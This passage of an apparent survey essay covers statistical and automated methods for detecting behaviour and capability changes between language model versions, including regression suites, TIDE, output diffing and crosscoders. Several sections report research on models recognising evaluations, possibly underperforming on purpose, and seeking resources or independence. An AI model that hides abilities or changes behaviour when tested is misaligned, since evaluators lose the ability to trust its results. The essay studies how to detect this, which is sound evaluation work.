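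Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, which developers do not repeat for a released model, while cheap and frequent fine-tuning changes its behaviour. Capability should therefore stay the same while behaviour changes. In a talk that October, they summed up the GPT-4 results by noting that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring out the capability. Their expectation was reasonable for two versions three months apart, but it is less safe when a developer continues pretraining on new text between versions, as Alibaba did to make Qwen2.5-Math.

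The comparison also included a less noticed check on randomness. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion questions changed between March and June. Two runs of the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version differed on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was a real change between versions. Few comparisons from that period included such a baseline.

### Updates under an unchanged name

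Businesses that build on a model have reason to run these tests because the model can change while they are using it. By November 2023, OpenAI had twice updated the model it offered as gpt-3.5-turbo. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied how such changes affect one task, deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They tested five GPT-3.5 models with four prompts on two collections of text, and treated each of the ten pairs of older and newer models as a possible update.

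On average, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong in an update. Even updates that raised the overall score nearly always made some right answers wrong. Randomness accounts for only part of this, because in 64% of the cases where an answer went wrong, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs.

A test that used only one prompt could show a loss where another prompt would have shown a gain. When gpt-3.5-turbo moved from its March to its June version, accuracy on general web comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on web comments by about 12 points on average and lowered it on discussions among programmers by about 17, and the direction of each change was the same with every prompt.

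Some of this is probably a change in disposition. Only 41 of the 1,000 web comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than any model scored with any prompt. Accuracy on these comments therefore largely measures how rarely a model answers "toxic".

Ma and colleagues conclude that a test should pass or fail on a slice, meaning a group of similar questions, because a single changed answer means little and the overall average is too coarse. They also conclude that testers should record the prompt version as well as the model version, and allow for randomness when deciding whether a test has failed.

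*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a small study, tries to turn such advice into a procedure. It proposes that a company write down what it requires of a model, group its tests by the kind of damage a failure would do, and refuse an update that misses any requirement. In the paper's example, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may contain a security flaw. The researchers tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and running each three to five times. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable across the models, while structured output changed more.

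Their most striking case is a database function that passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 on one day and failed a test for safe encoding on the next. They suggest that Anthropic may have changed something in its infrastructure. To show that this can happen, they cite Anthropic's own account of three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Sonnet 4's requests. But they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so ordinary randomness could explain the case too. Repeating the tests does not reveal the cause. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that benchmarks in general expose the symptoms of a change but not its origin.

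Three to five runs are also too few for the rules in the example. A model that gets the format right 95% of the time will pass five runs in a row 77% of the time, so it would usually meet the requirement of perfect formatting. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. The larger problem for catching new abilities is that these rules flag only declines in performance. A version that has learned to write working attack code passes all of them if it still formats its output correctly.

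### Changes that an average hides

Gains and losses in different skills can cancel out in a test's total score. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the groups of questions where this happens, and applies it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on DROP, a test in which the model reads a passage and then has to count, compare or calculate. The two models' total scores differed by 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower than GPT-5.2 on the questions TIDE labelled large-number computation. It also scored 11.8 points lower on adding up figures for a single sports team and 12.5 points higher on picking out locations.

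An average can mask a new ability as easily as a lost one. If the two models had been released in the opposite order, the same figures would show a 41.2-point gain with almost no change in the total.

TIDE starts from a table that records how each model did on each question. A language model reads the questions and their reference answers, though not the tested models' replies, and proposes ten rules for sorting the questions into two to five groups. One rule might sort them by whether the answer is a number, a name or a date. The language model then sorts the questions by every rule, and TIDE keeps the rule with the highest score:

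score = (½ × fall in variance within each model + ½ × rise in spread between models) × balance

Variance within a model is low when the model gets nearly everything in a group right or nearly everything wrong. Spread between models is high when their averages on a group differ. Balance is the size of the smallest group divided by the size it would have in an equal split, so rules that put almost everything in one group score low on it. TIDE then repeats the process inside each group, producing a tree whose final branches are the slices.

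For example, suppose two versions each solve half of 400 questions, and a rule splits the questions into 200 about names and 200 about sums. The old version solves 80% of the name questions and 20% of the sums, and the new version does the reverse. The variance of right-or-wrong scores is p(1 − p), where p is the share solved, so the split lowers the variance within each version from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 0.09. The versions' averages were equal before the split, but within each group one is now 0.3 above their midpoint and the other 0.3 below, so the variance between versions rises from 0 to 0.3² = 0.09. The rule scores 0.09, while a rule unrelated to the difference would score about zero.

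The team grew each tree on 1,500 questions and measured the slices on another 1,500 to guard against chance patterns. The weakest slices were 13.6 points below a model's average when the team used the scoring to choose among the proposed rules, but only 1.5 points below when it chose among the same rules at random.

The TIDE paper does not report the size of the slice with the 41.2-point loss, so it is unclear how much the loss means. The method's stated minimum is 100 questions per slice, and with about that many, the loss is clearly real. But 41.2% is also 7 out of 17, and 11.8% is 2 out of 17, so the slice could be far smaller than that. In a slice of 17, the loss could be seven questions newly wrong and none newly right, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time in any one slice. The two trees that the paper prints in full, both for other benchmarks, have 27 and 31 slices. Among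 30 slices, chance could produce at least one result that extreme up to 38% of the time.

In another of these trees, for the reasoning benchmark BBH, two models differ by 100 points on a slice about recommending similar films and by 85 points on one about dates. Because the models are advanced and the questions are easy, these gaps look more like a problem with answer format than a missing skill. A tester should read the replies in a slice with a surprising gap before attributing the gap to a difference in ability.

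TIDE can also miss new abilities. When every model fails a set of questions, the results don't vary, so the method has no basis for separating those questions from the rest. If the older models all fail chess puzzles, for example, a tree built from their results will leave the puzzles scattered among other hard questions. The tester has to add the new version's results and rebuild the tree to group them.

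### When is a difference larger than chance?

Suppose that a suite has 500 questions, and the old version answers 300 of them correctly (60.0%). The new version gets 318 right (63.6%). Someone who knew only the totals might treat them as two separate samples, like polls of different voters. The standard error of the difference is then

√(2 × 0.618 × 0.382 / 500) = 3.07 points,

where 0.618 is the average of the two scores. The gain of 3.6 points is only 1.17 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 24% of the time.

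But the two versions answered the same questions, and most of the variation between separate samples comes from some questions being harder than others. McNemar's test removes it by looking only at the questions where the result changed. Say that the new version got 30 questions right that the old one had got wrong, and 12 wrong that the old one had got right. If nothing had really changed, each of these 42 questions would be as likely to move in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

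z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.78,

and the p-value is about 0.0055, or 0.008 by an exact calculation. What looked like noise is fairly good evidence of a gain. To get equally strong evidence from separate samples, the tester would need about 2,800 questions for each version. This is a good reason to keep every individual answer, since two published averages do not say how many questions moved each way.

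GPT-4's coding score, for example, rose from 26 of 50 problems to 35 when the formatting marks were removed. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the p-value is about 0.07. A paired test, which compares the scores problem by problem, could give much stronger evidence, but it can't be calculated from the totals alone.

A suite with wide coverage carries the opposite risk of false alarms. If a tester checks 200 slices at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, about 10 will appear to have changed by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the level by the number of slices, which gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. A slice then needs at least 13 questions newly right and none newly wrong to count as changed, compared with 6 for a single planned test. A slice with 10 questions could never qualify, even if the new version solved all of them and the old one none.

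Treating the first round as a search usually works better. The tester notes which slices raised an alarm, writes new questions for the skills they cover, and tests both versions again. If 10 of the alarms were false, an average of 0.5 would pass a second test at the 5% level, while a real ability should show up again. The gain will often look smaller the second time, because some slices stood out in the first round partly by luck.

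Detecting an ability that a model shows only rarely takes many attempts. A version that fails all of 300 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 1%, since a model with that rate would fail every one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A 1% success rate matters when an attacker can easily try again and can tell when an attempt has worked.

A single success proves that a model can do a task, as long as it had not memorized the answer, but it doesn't prove that the previous version couldn't. The new version might succeed in 3 of 300 attempts and the old version in none of 300, but two equally able models would produce a split that uneven about a quarter of the time. For six successes against none, the figure is about 3%.

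### Testing the suite itself

These calculations assume that the suite works as intended. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that a tester should check this first. (This is Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.) The paper is about disposition, and its main test measures whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources, access or independence than its task needs. The test has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan counts these as 30 independent questions, not 180, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree.

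Kaplan started with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 set-ups, matching the expected 5%. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models' answers. The AI model that classified the answers contributed only 2 to 16% of the noise, so adding questions improves the measurement much more than using a better classifier.

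Kaplan next caused changes of known strength by fine-tuning copies of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all, and everything else stayed the same. Kaplan always compared against the copy trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also change a model.

Kaplan also stated the test's resolution, the smallest change it would detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors). Evaluators who find no change can use this figure to say how large a change they might have missed. The resolution was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

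The table shows how far Qwen's rate of acceptable answers moved, in points, relative to the copy trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen answers at once | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

Up to 75%, the change disappeared from the answers when the model reasoned first, although the weights were the same with and without reasoning. At 75%, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of the change, even though the model had usually not finished thinking when Kaplan cut it off. Even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide part of it. Kaplan checked whether the model was planning bad answers and then concealing them, and found that it rarely did. One suggested explanation is that the training examples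 contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it. A tester who used only the default setting would have missed a large change in the model's inclinations.

The average also hid the change in self-interest. In a preliminary run over seven dispositions, the combined score moved by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the dispositions that had moved most. On these questions, self-interest fell by 12 points, an example of an effect that shrinks when it is retested.

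Much of this also applies to tests of ability. A null test requires one extra run of each version. The resolution is just as easy to state. In the example with 500 questions, 42 of which changed, it is 2.8 × √42 / 500, or about 3.6 points. The gain found in that example was the same size, and a gain of that size would go unnoticed about one time in five. Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 6,600 questions if the same share of answers changed.

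Testing the suite on models given known amounts of training in a new skill would also be useful, though it takes more work. An evaluator could train copies of an open model on increasing numbers of chess games and record how many games it takes before the suite detects a change. If the suite still detects nothing when a copy plays well, it would have missed the same ability appearing unannounced in a new version.

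Reasoning may not have the same effect here. Models usually perform better with reasoning, so a tester measuring the most a model can do should leave it on. But an older version may reach, through long reasoning, an answer that a newer version gives immediately, and then the gain in knowledge shows only with reasoning off. Kaplan's experiments do not test this, and they used two small models changed by deliberate fine-tuning rather than by a developer's update.

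### Tests that a model recognises, and skills that nobody listed

A test suite measures how a model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves elsewhere. Kaplan reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models can often tell when they are being tested. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The effect on behaviour is less clear. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention that they are being tested.

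Two AI judges rated Kaplan's own questions 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test. The questions that looked most like tests did not show more or less change than the others. This is some reassurance about changes that nobody is trying to hide, but not about a model that holds back on purpose.

Comparing two versions of a model mostly cancels the error from an overly harsh judge, because the judge is too harsh on both. The error from a model recognising that it is being tested cancels only if both versions recognise the tests equally often and react in the same way. A newer version may be better at spotting a test, and if it then does less than it can, a real gain will look like no change or even a loss. Fixed suites are especially prone to this problem because their questions stay the same and can end up in later training data. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use,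 which makes the tests harder to recognise but gives up some of the comparability that a fixed suite is meant to provide.

The other limit is that a suite tests only what its writers thought to include. Chishti and colleagues wrote prompts for the failures they expected, and say they cannot guarantee coverage. TIDE can regroup the questions in a benchmark but cannot add a subject that the benchmark lacks. Even with paired statistics and a null test, a suite without chess would not have revealed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play it.

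## Can comparing outputs reveal abilities nobody thought to test?

A regression suite covers only the skills its writers listed. Model diffing tries to get round this by comparing two models directly and letting the differences suggest what to test. The simplest kind needs only the models' written answers, so outsiders can use it on closed models. It has four steps:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to both versions.
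2. A third language model reads each pair of answers and describes how they differ.
3. A program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. A judge, usually another language model, checks each hypothesis on answers to new prompts.

Comparing outputs doesn't require anyone to specify in advance what the difference might be. But someone still has to choose the prompts, and the third model has to detect the difference when it appears.

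### A search built for style

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach that later methods build on in *VibeCheck*. They wanted to measure "vibes", the traits by which users recognise a model, such as a formal or friendly tone. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes scales on which they differ. Two other models then judge which answer in each new pair lies further along each scale. The system drops a scale if the judges rarely agree or if it doesn't separate the models being compared. It then looks for more scales in the pairs whose answers the remaining scales fail to tell apart.

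In real conversations, Llama 3 was rated friendlier and funnier than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Scores on scales for traits like these were enough to identify which model had written an answer about 80% of the time.

For mathematics, Dunlap and colleagues controlled for ability by using only problems that both GPT-4o and a large Llama model had solved. Style alone was then enough to identify the model 97% of the time, partly because Llama put its steps under headings and explained them at length. This restriction suited their purpose, but it excluded the problems that only one model solved, which a search for new skills needs. They also warn that when two models differ greatly in accuracy, their method may find mainly differences related to accuracy, though these would be useful to someone looking for new abilities.

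The model that describes the differences can miss some of them. In an earlier study, 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences they had noted, but not that ChatGPT may make up facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which described the differences, missed this one because it also makes up facts. It could plausibly miss a new skill for a similar reason. For example, a model that cannot play chess may not recognize that one of two replies is a good move.

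### Everyday prompts and two versions of Gemini

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, applied an improved version of the method to model updates. They used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept another 500 for checking. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences. Before grouping the descriptions, the program replaced the models' names with a neutral word, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" went into the same group. It then discarded any group in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions pointed to the same model.

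The judge reads a hypothesis and a pair of answers without knowing which model the hypothesis favours. It picks the answer that fits better, or neither. Kempf and colleagues calculate two figures from its choices:

frequency = pairs where the judge picks an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the expected model's answer / pairs where it picks an answer

Earlier work scored each hypothesis with a single number equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of the prompts and is always right scores 0.1, but so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A new skill would usually resemble the first hypothesis, so a search for skills should keep frequency and accuracy separate.

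The team compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. The hypothesis that the preview uses more tables had a frequency of 11.4% and an accuracy of 96.5%, which means that the judge picked an answer in 57 of the 500 pairs and chose the preview's in 55. A direct count confirmed the hypothesis, with tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. The share of answers with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had documented neither change. Both are changes of disposition, since the stable version could already make tables but did so less often. Most of the other hypotheses were weaker, and the average accuracy for this pair of models was 63%.

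The method can also find rare differences if they are stark enough. Kempf and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the pairs, but it was right for every pair it applied to.

Comparing outputs failed on a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The model did make this assumption when Kempf and colleagues asked it questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The team collected 200 answers to each of these prompts from the original model and the altered one. Fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 promising prompts gave the same result. The judge was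 also unreliable. It counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another.

Comparing outputs can miss a new skill that affects few everyday prompts. If the skill affects one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and one or two examples are too few to form a group. The tester would need 10,000 prompts to expect ten examples.

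### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind replaced the fixed prompts with an agent, a language model that decides what to ask next. The agent can send prompts to both models and request up to five answers at a time from each. It has ten turns to find a difference, try to refute it and write a report. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical until it finds evidence that they differ. The team runs the agent 50 times for each pair of models, each time from a different starting prompt.

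When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. The team also planted odd behaviours by giving one model a hidden instruction that applied only to some prompts. In one case, the model had to reply in French to any prompt of fewer than 30 words. An agent worked out that it used French below about 175 characters and English above about 180. The agents were generally better at finding what had changed than at finding which prompts triggered the change. One planted behaviour was triggered by a spelling error in the prompt, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. The one published report for that case missed the behaviour and instead described how the models answer "Are you Gemini?"

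The team then tested whether seeing two models helps. It gave a nearly identical agent access to the altered model alone and planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in Python code. The agent that saw both models almost always did better. In one example, it reported the changed indentation, while the agent with a single model reported that the model calls all its fictional cats and dogs Barnaby. The advantage should be at least as large for abilities, because a correct answer doesn't look odd by itself and only the older version's failure shows that the ability is new.

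For each of three pairs of Gemini models, the team published the three findings that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as the most interesting. Seven of the nine concern style, habits or refusals. For example, Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly names its story heroes Elias Thorne. The other two concern whether a model gets something right. Gemini 2.5 Flash misreads certain unformatted Python code and misses an error in it, while Gemini 3 Flash finds the error.

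The last finding is the clearest difference in ability. When the agent asked for text of an exact length, such as 41 characters or 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash produced it every time in natural sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the length and wrote disjointed fragments. Nobody had told the agent to test this, though the starting prompts may have helped, since one asks for a summary in exactly three sentences and another for the letter A exactly 50 times. Exact length is also easy to check by counting, so the agent could see that one model was right without judging which answer was better.

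The cause of the ability is less clear. Gemini 3 Flash may have drafted and counted in hidden reasoning more than the older model did, but the agent has access only to final answers. A tester could check by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to write several drafts and count each one. If it then succeeds, the difference is largely in how each model approaches the task by default.

The agents did not find the Gemma model's assumption about gender even when they wrote their own prompts. They reported instead that the altered model writes shorter answers, uses less formatting and no longer identifies itself as an AI before offering support. Google DeepMind confirmed these differences in spot checks and attributes the failure to the model's fine-tuning, which had changed much more than intended. That explanation is fair, but a new version of a commercial model also changes in many ways at once. Each run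 ends when the agent has confirmed one difference, so 50 runs can keep reporting the most obvious ones. The agents might find more if each received a list of the differences from earlier runs, much as VibeCheck looks for new scales where the old ones fail.

### Checking hypotheses without fooling oneself

A search that produces many hypotheses will confirm some by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to address this problem. The researchers sort prompts into groups on related topics. For each group, one model is shown about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and writes a single hypothesis about how they differ. Another model then reads the hypothesis and one answer to a new prompt, without being told which of the two models wrote it,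 and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one or the other. The hypothesis passes if the scores for the two models' answers differ by more than chance would explain.

To allow for the number of hypotheses, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of hypotheses, and accepts the first k hypotheses. If 10 of 50 hypotheses have p-values of 0.008, all 10 pass, because the limit for the tenth is 0.05 × 10 / 50 = 0.010. None would pass if the tester instead divided the 5% level by 50, which gives a limit of 0.001.

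The team tried this on three pairs of models with three collections of prompts. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs:

| Change to the model | Statements about character and opinions (135 hypotheses) | Text openings, many about people (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
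| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. Probably no one would have written a test for that in advance. The model whose knowledge of Harry Potter had been removed gave more incomplete and incorrect answers, but this was clear only on prompts about people and similar subjects. An evaluator who used only the statements about character would have found no difference.

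Pope and colleagues point out that a hypothesis can pass even if part of it is false. Their hypotheses often combine several differences, because more clues make it easier to tell the models apart. That makes it risky to infer an ability from a pass. If the hypothesis is that the new version uses headings and makes fewer algebra mistakes, it could pass because of the headings alone, so a tester would have to check the algebra separately.

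### One model that invents tasks for another

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) look for abilities directly by having one model, the "scientist", generate families of tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist writes each family as a short program containing instructions, several examples and a scoring method. Code checks the answers to tasks that have one right answer, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The scientist then adjusts the difficulty based on the subject's results. A filter discards tasks too similar to earlier ones, and the process repeats.

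With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. The tasks ranged from legal texts to musical notation, and about a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for creatures that communicate by echolocation. The results therefore depend heavily on the model that invents the tasks, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several.

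They also ran the first set of tasks on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o did better in almost every area, though by less in creative writing. The same comparison would work for two versions of one model.

The scoring is the weak point. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and the automated scores agreed with theirs with an F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. F1 is a poor guide here because most of the answers were correct:

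| | Scored correct automatically | Scored incorrect automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Humans judged correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| Humans judged incorrect | 17.0% | 4.5% |

The automated scoring accepted 79% (17.0 / 21.5) of the answers that people judged incorrect. On the same data, a judge that called every answer correct would have reached an F1 of 0.88, slightly higher than the automated scoring's F1. The reviewers may also have made mistakes, particularly on the hardest tasks, where agreement was lowest. But an evaluator who relied on these scores could easily report an ability that a model does not have.

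### From style to skill

Each method would need changes before it could search for new skills reliably:

| Method | Main obstacle to finding skills | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| VibeCheck | its mathematics test drops problems that only one model solved | keep those problems and study them first |
| Kempf and colleagues | everyday prompts, and a judge without an answer key | specialist prompts with known answers |
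| Google DeepMind's agents | each run stops at one difference, usually of style | tools for checking answers, and a list of differences already found |
| Pope and colleagues | the test asks which model wrote an answer | test one claim at a time and score whether answers are correct |
| Lu and colleagues | a lenient judge for open-ended tasks | use only tasks that code can score, and run both versions |

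Kempf and colleagues instruct their judge to ignore factual correctness unless the hypothesis requires it, and not to use outside knowledge. The judge can reliably detect that an answer contains a table, but it can't reliably check whether an integral is right. For many hard tasks, a program can quickly check answers that are difficult to find, such as the factors of a large number or code that must pass a set of tests.

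When answers are scored as right or wrong, the tester can also group tasks by the results. Chen and colleagues' method for sorting benchmark questions, TIDE, does this, and they compared it with EvalTree, which groups questions by meaning. On the reading test DROP, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.5 points below its average on the weakest group from TIDE, compared with 2.1 points below on the weakest group from EvalTree.

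As in a regression suite, the tasks also have to be hard enough for the older version to fail. Google DeepMind's starting prompts include the capital of Australia and the equation 3x + 7 = 22, which any recent model can handle. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a way to make tasks harder step by step by giving a model an earlier family of tasks and having it invent a more complex one. To compare versions, it would make sense for the scientist to make the tasks harder until the older version consistently failed. The tester would then give those tasks to both versions again.

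Specialist prompts are harder to generate automatically, because a model asked for varied prompts tends to produce what people usually ask chatbots. A tester could instead take random pages from many technical and hobby sources, cut them off partway and have both versions continue them. The test would then include material such as guitar tablature and crystallography files without anyone having to think of it.

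### Would such a search have found the chess ability?

Suppose an evaluator in September 2023 had compared text-davinci-003, which broke the rules in nearly every chess game, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which played well. With everyday prompts, the evaluator would almost certainly have missed the difference. If one prompt in 2,000 contained a chess game, a sample of 1,000 would include at most one such prompt about 91% of the time. Even a single chess prompt might not have revealed the difference, because both models could probably answer a common first move and would differ only further into a game.

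An agent that writes its own prompts would have had a better chance of finding the chess skill. None of Google DeepMind's 50 starting prompts mentions chess, but the agent has instructions to explore widely, and chess is an obvious thing to try. The models also keep no memory between messages, so the agent would have to send the whole list of moves each time, which is close to the format that revealed the skill.

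Comparing two models' chess moves would still require enough positions and a reliable way to spot illegal moves. Suppose the older model breaks the rules in 20% of middle-game positions and the newer one almost never does. In five replies, the older model would make no illegal moves about a third of the time, so the two models could easily look the same. With 50 positions and a chess program to check the moves, the older model would be expected to fail about ten times and the newer one not at all. If the older model fails in ten positions where the newer one succeeds, and the reverse never happens, the p-value is about 0.002.

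Lu and colleagues' method could have produced such a test by itself, since a scientist model can write a chess task along with code to check the moves, but it is far from certain that it would have. One of the 25 broad categories of tasks invented for GPT-4o covers game design and strategy, but none is named for playing board games. The method also has the model being tested reason step by step before it answers. Slatton's first chess program, built on GPT-4, used that approach and lost badly, so the search might have recorded chess as a failure for both models.

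The most promising approach compares how well two models predict existing text, without asking them to write anything. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses a corpus of about 80 million words and records the probability that each model gives each word, together with a numerical description of the word and its context. A small network sorts the words into up to 3,000 overlapping groups. The method keeps a group if the models' probabilities typically differ by more than 0.1, or by a factor of more than about 2.7. A language model then labels what the words in each group have in common. The groups can be specific, such as "were" in the phrase "if you were" or archaic spellings, which larger models predict better. The method also finds differences between models whose average loss is almost the same.

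Chess could stand out clearly in such a comparison. In the earlier invented example, learning the game made the right chess token about seven times as probable. If one word in 10,000 came from a chess game, the corpus would contain 8,000 such words, and a group needs only ten. The tester wouldn't have to think of testing chess, as long as the corpus included some games. But the small network might not give chess its own group, and a model can predict opening moves from memory, so the tester would still have to check the model's ability in real games.

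Other work on token probabilities gives mixed support. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that these probabilities can reveal the effects of fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, when the written answers do not. Kempf and colleagues looked at the points where the two Gemini versions differed most and found mainly formatting differences, such as one dollar sign or two around an equation. But they used answers written by one of the models, which are full of that model's usual formatting. In documents written by people, formatting should matter less and differences in skill may be easier to see. The tester needs the probabilities that each model assigns to a text the tester chooses. Anyone can calculate these for an open model, but the developer has to provide them for a closed one.

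## Can comparing the models' internals reveal them?

Anyone who has a model's weights can also examine its internal activity as it reads, which might reveal an ability that no prompt has brought out. Karvonen found a representation of a chessboard inside a small language model this way, but only by deciding in advance to look for one and training classifiers to read each square. An evaluator searching for an unannounced ability needs a method that lists the differences between two models without requiring a guess about what they are.

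### From activations to a shared dictionary

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. The list has 960 numbers in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, and several thousand in larger ones. Researchers usually think a model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in the list because each concept has its own direction, a pattern across the whole list. They call such a direction a feature. One feature might be active on French text and another on the names of chess pieces.

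A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find these directions. It rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

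The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the network could use thousands of features for every token, and few of them would mean anything to a person. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and names it.

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. Both models read the same text. Each feature has a single strength but two directions, one for model A and one for model B:

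‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) · (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If only model A uses a feature, its direction in B does nothing to reduce the error and still costs something, so training shrinks it towards zero. The usual test for whether a feature belongs to one model is therefore the relative length of its two directions:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with length 0.5 in both models has R = 0.5 and counts as shared. A feature with length 0.57 in model A and 0.03 in the other has R = 0.95 and counts as exclusive to A. If A is the new version, that feature is worth investigating as a possible sign of a new capability.

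### Features that only look exclusive

Many such leads are false. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The standard crosscoder classified 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most were not. The penalty on active features caused these errors in two ways.

The first error is "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to a model's activations whenever it is present. The crosscoder learns the contribution p that minimises (c − p)² + λp, which is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ = 0.4 and a concept contributes 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, the crosscoder learns 0.8 for the chat model and zero for the base model. The concept then appears to be exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at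 a fifth of the strength.

In the second error, "latent decoupling", the crosscoder represents a shared concept in different ways for the two models. It might use one feature for the chat model and another for the base model, with both always active at the same time. The pair reconstructs the activations as well as one shared feature would and incurs the same training penalty, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features, each supposedly exclusive to one model, that pointed in the same direction.

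To catch both errors, the team calculates how well a rescaled copy of a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model explains the base model's activations. The team does this separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. If the copy explains much of either part, the base model has the concept too.

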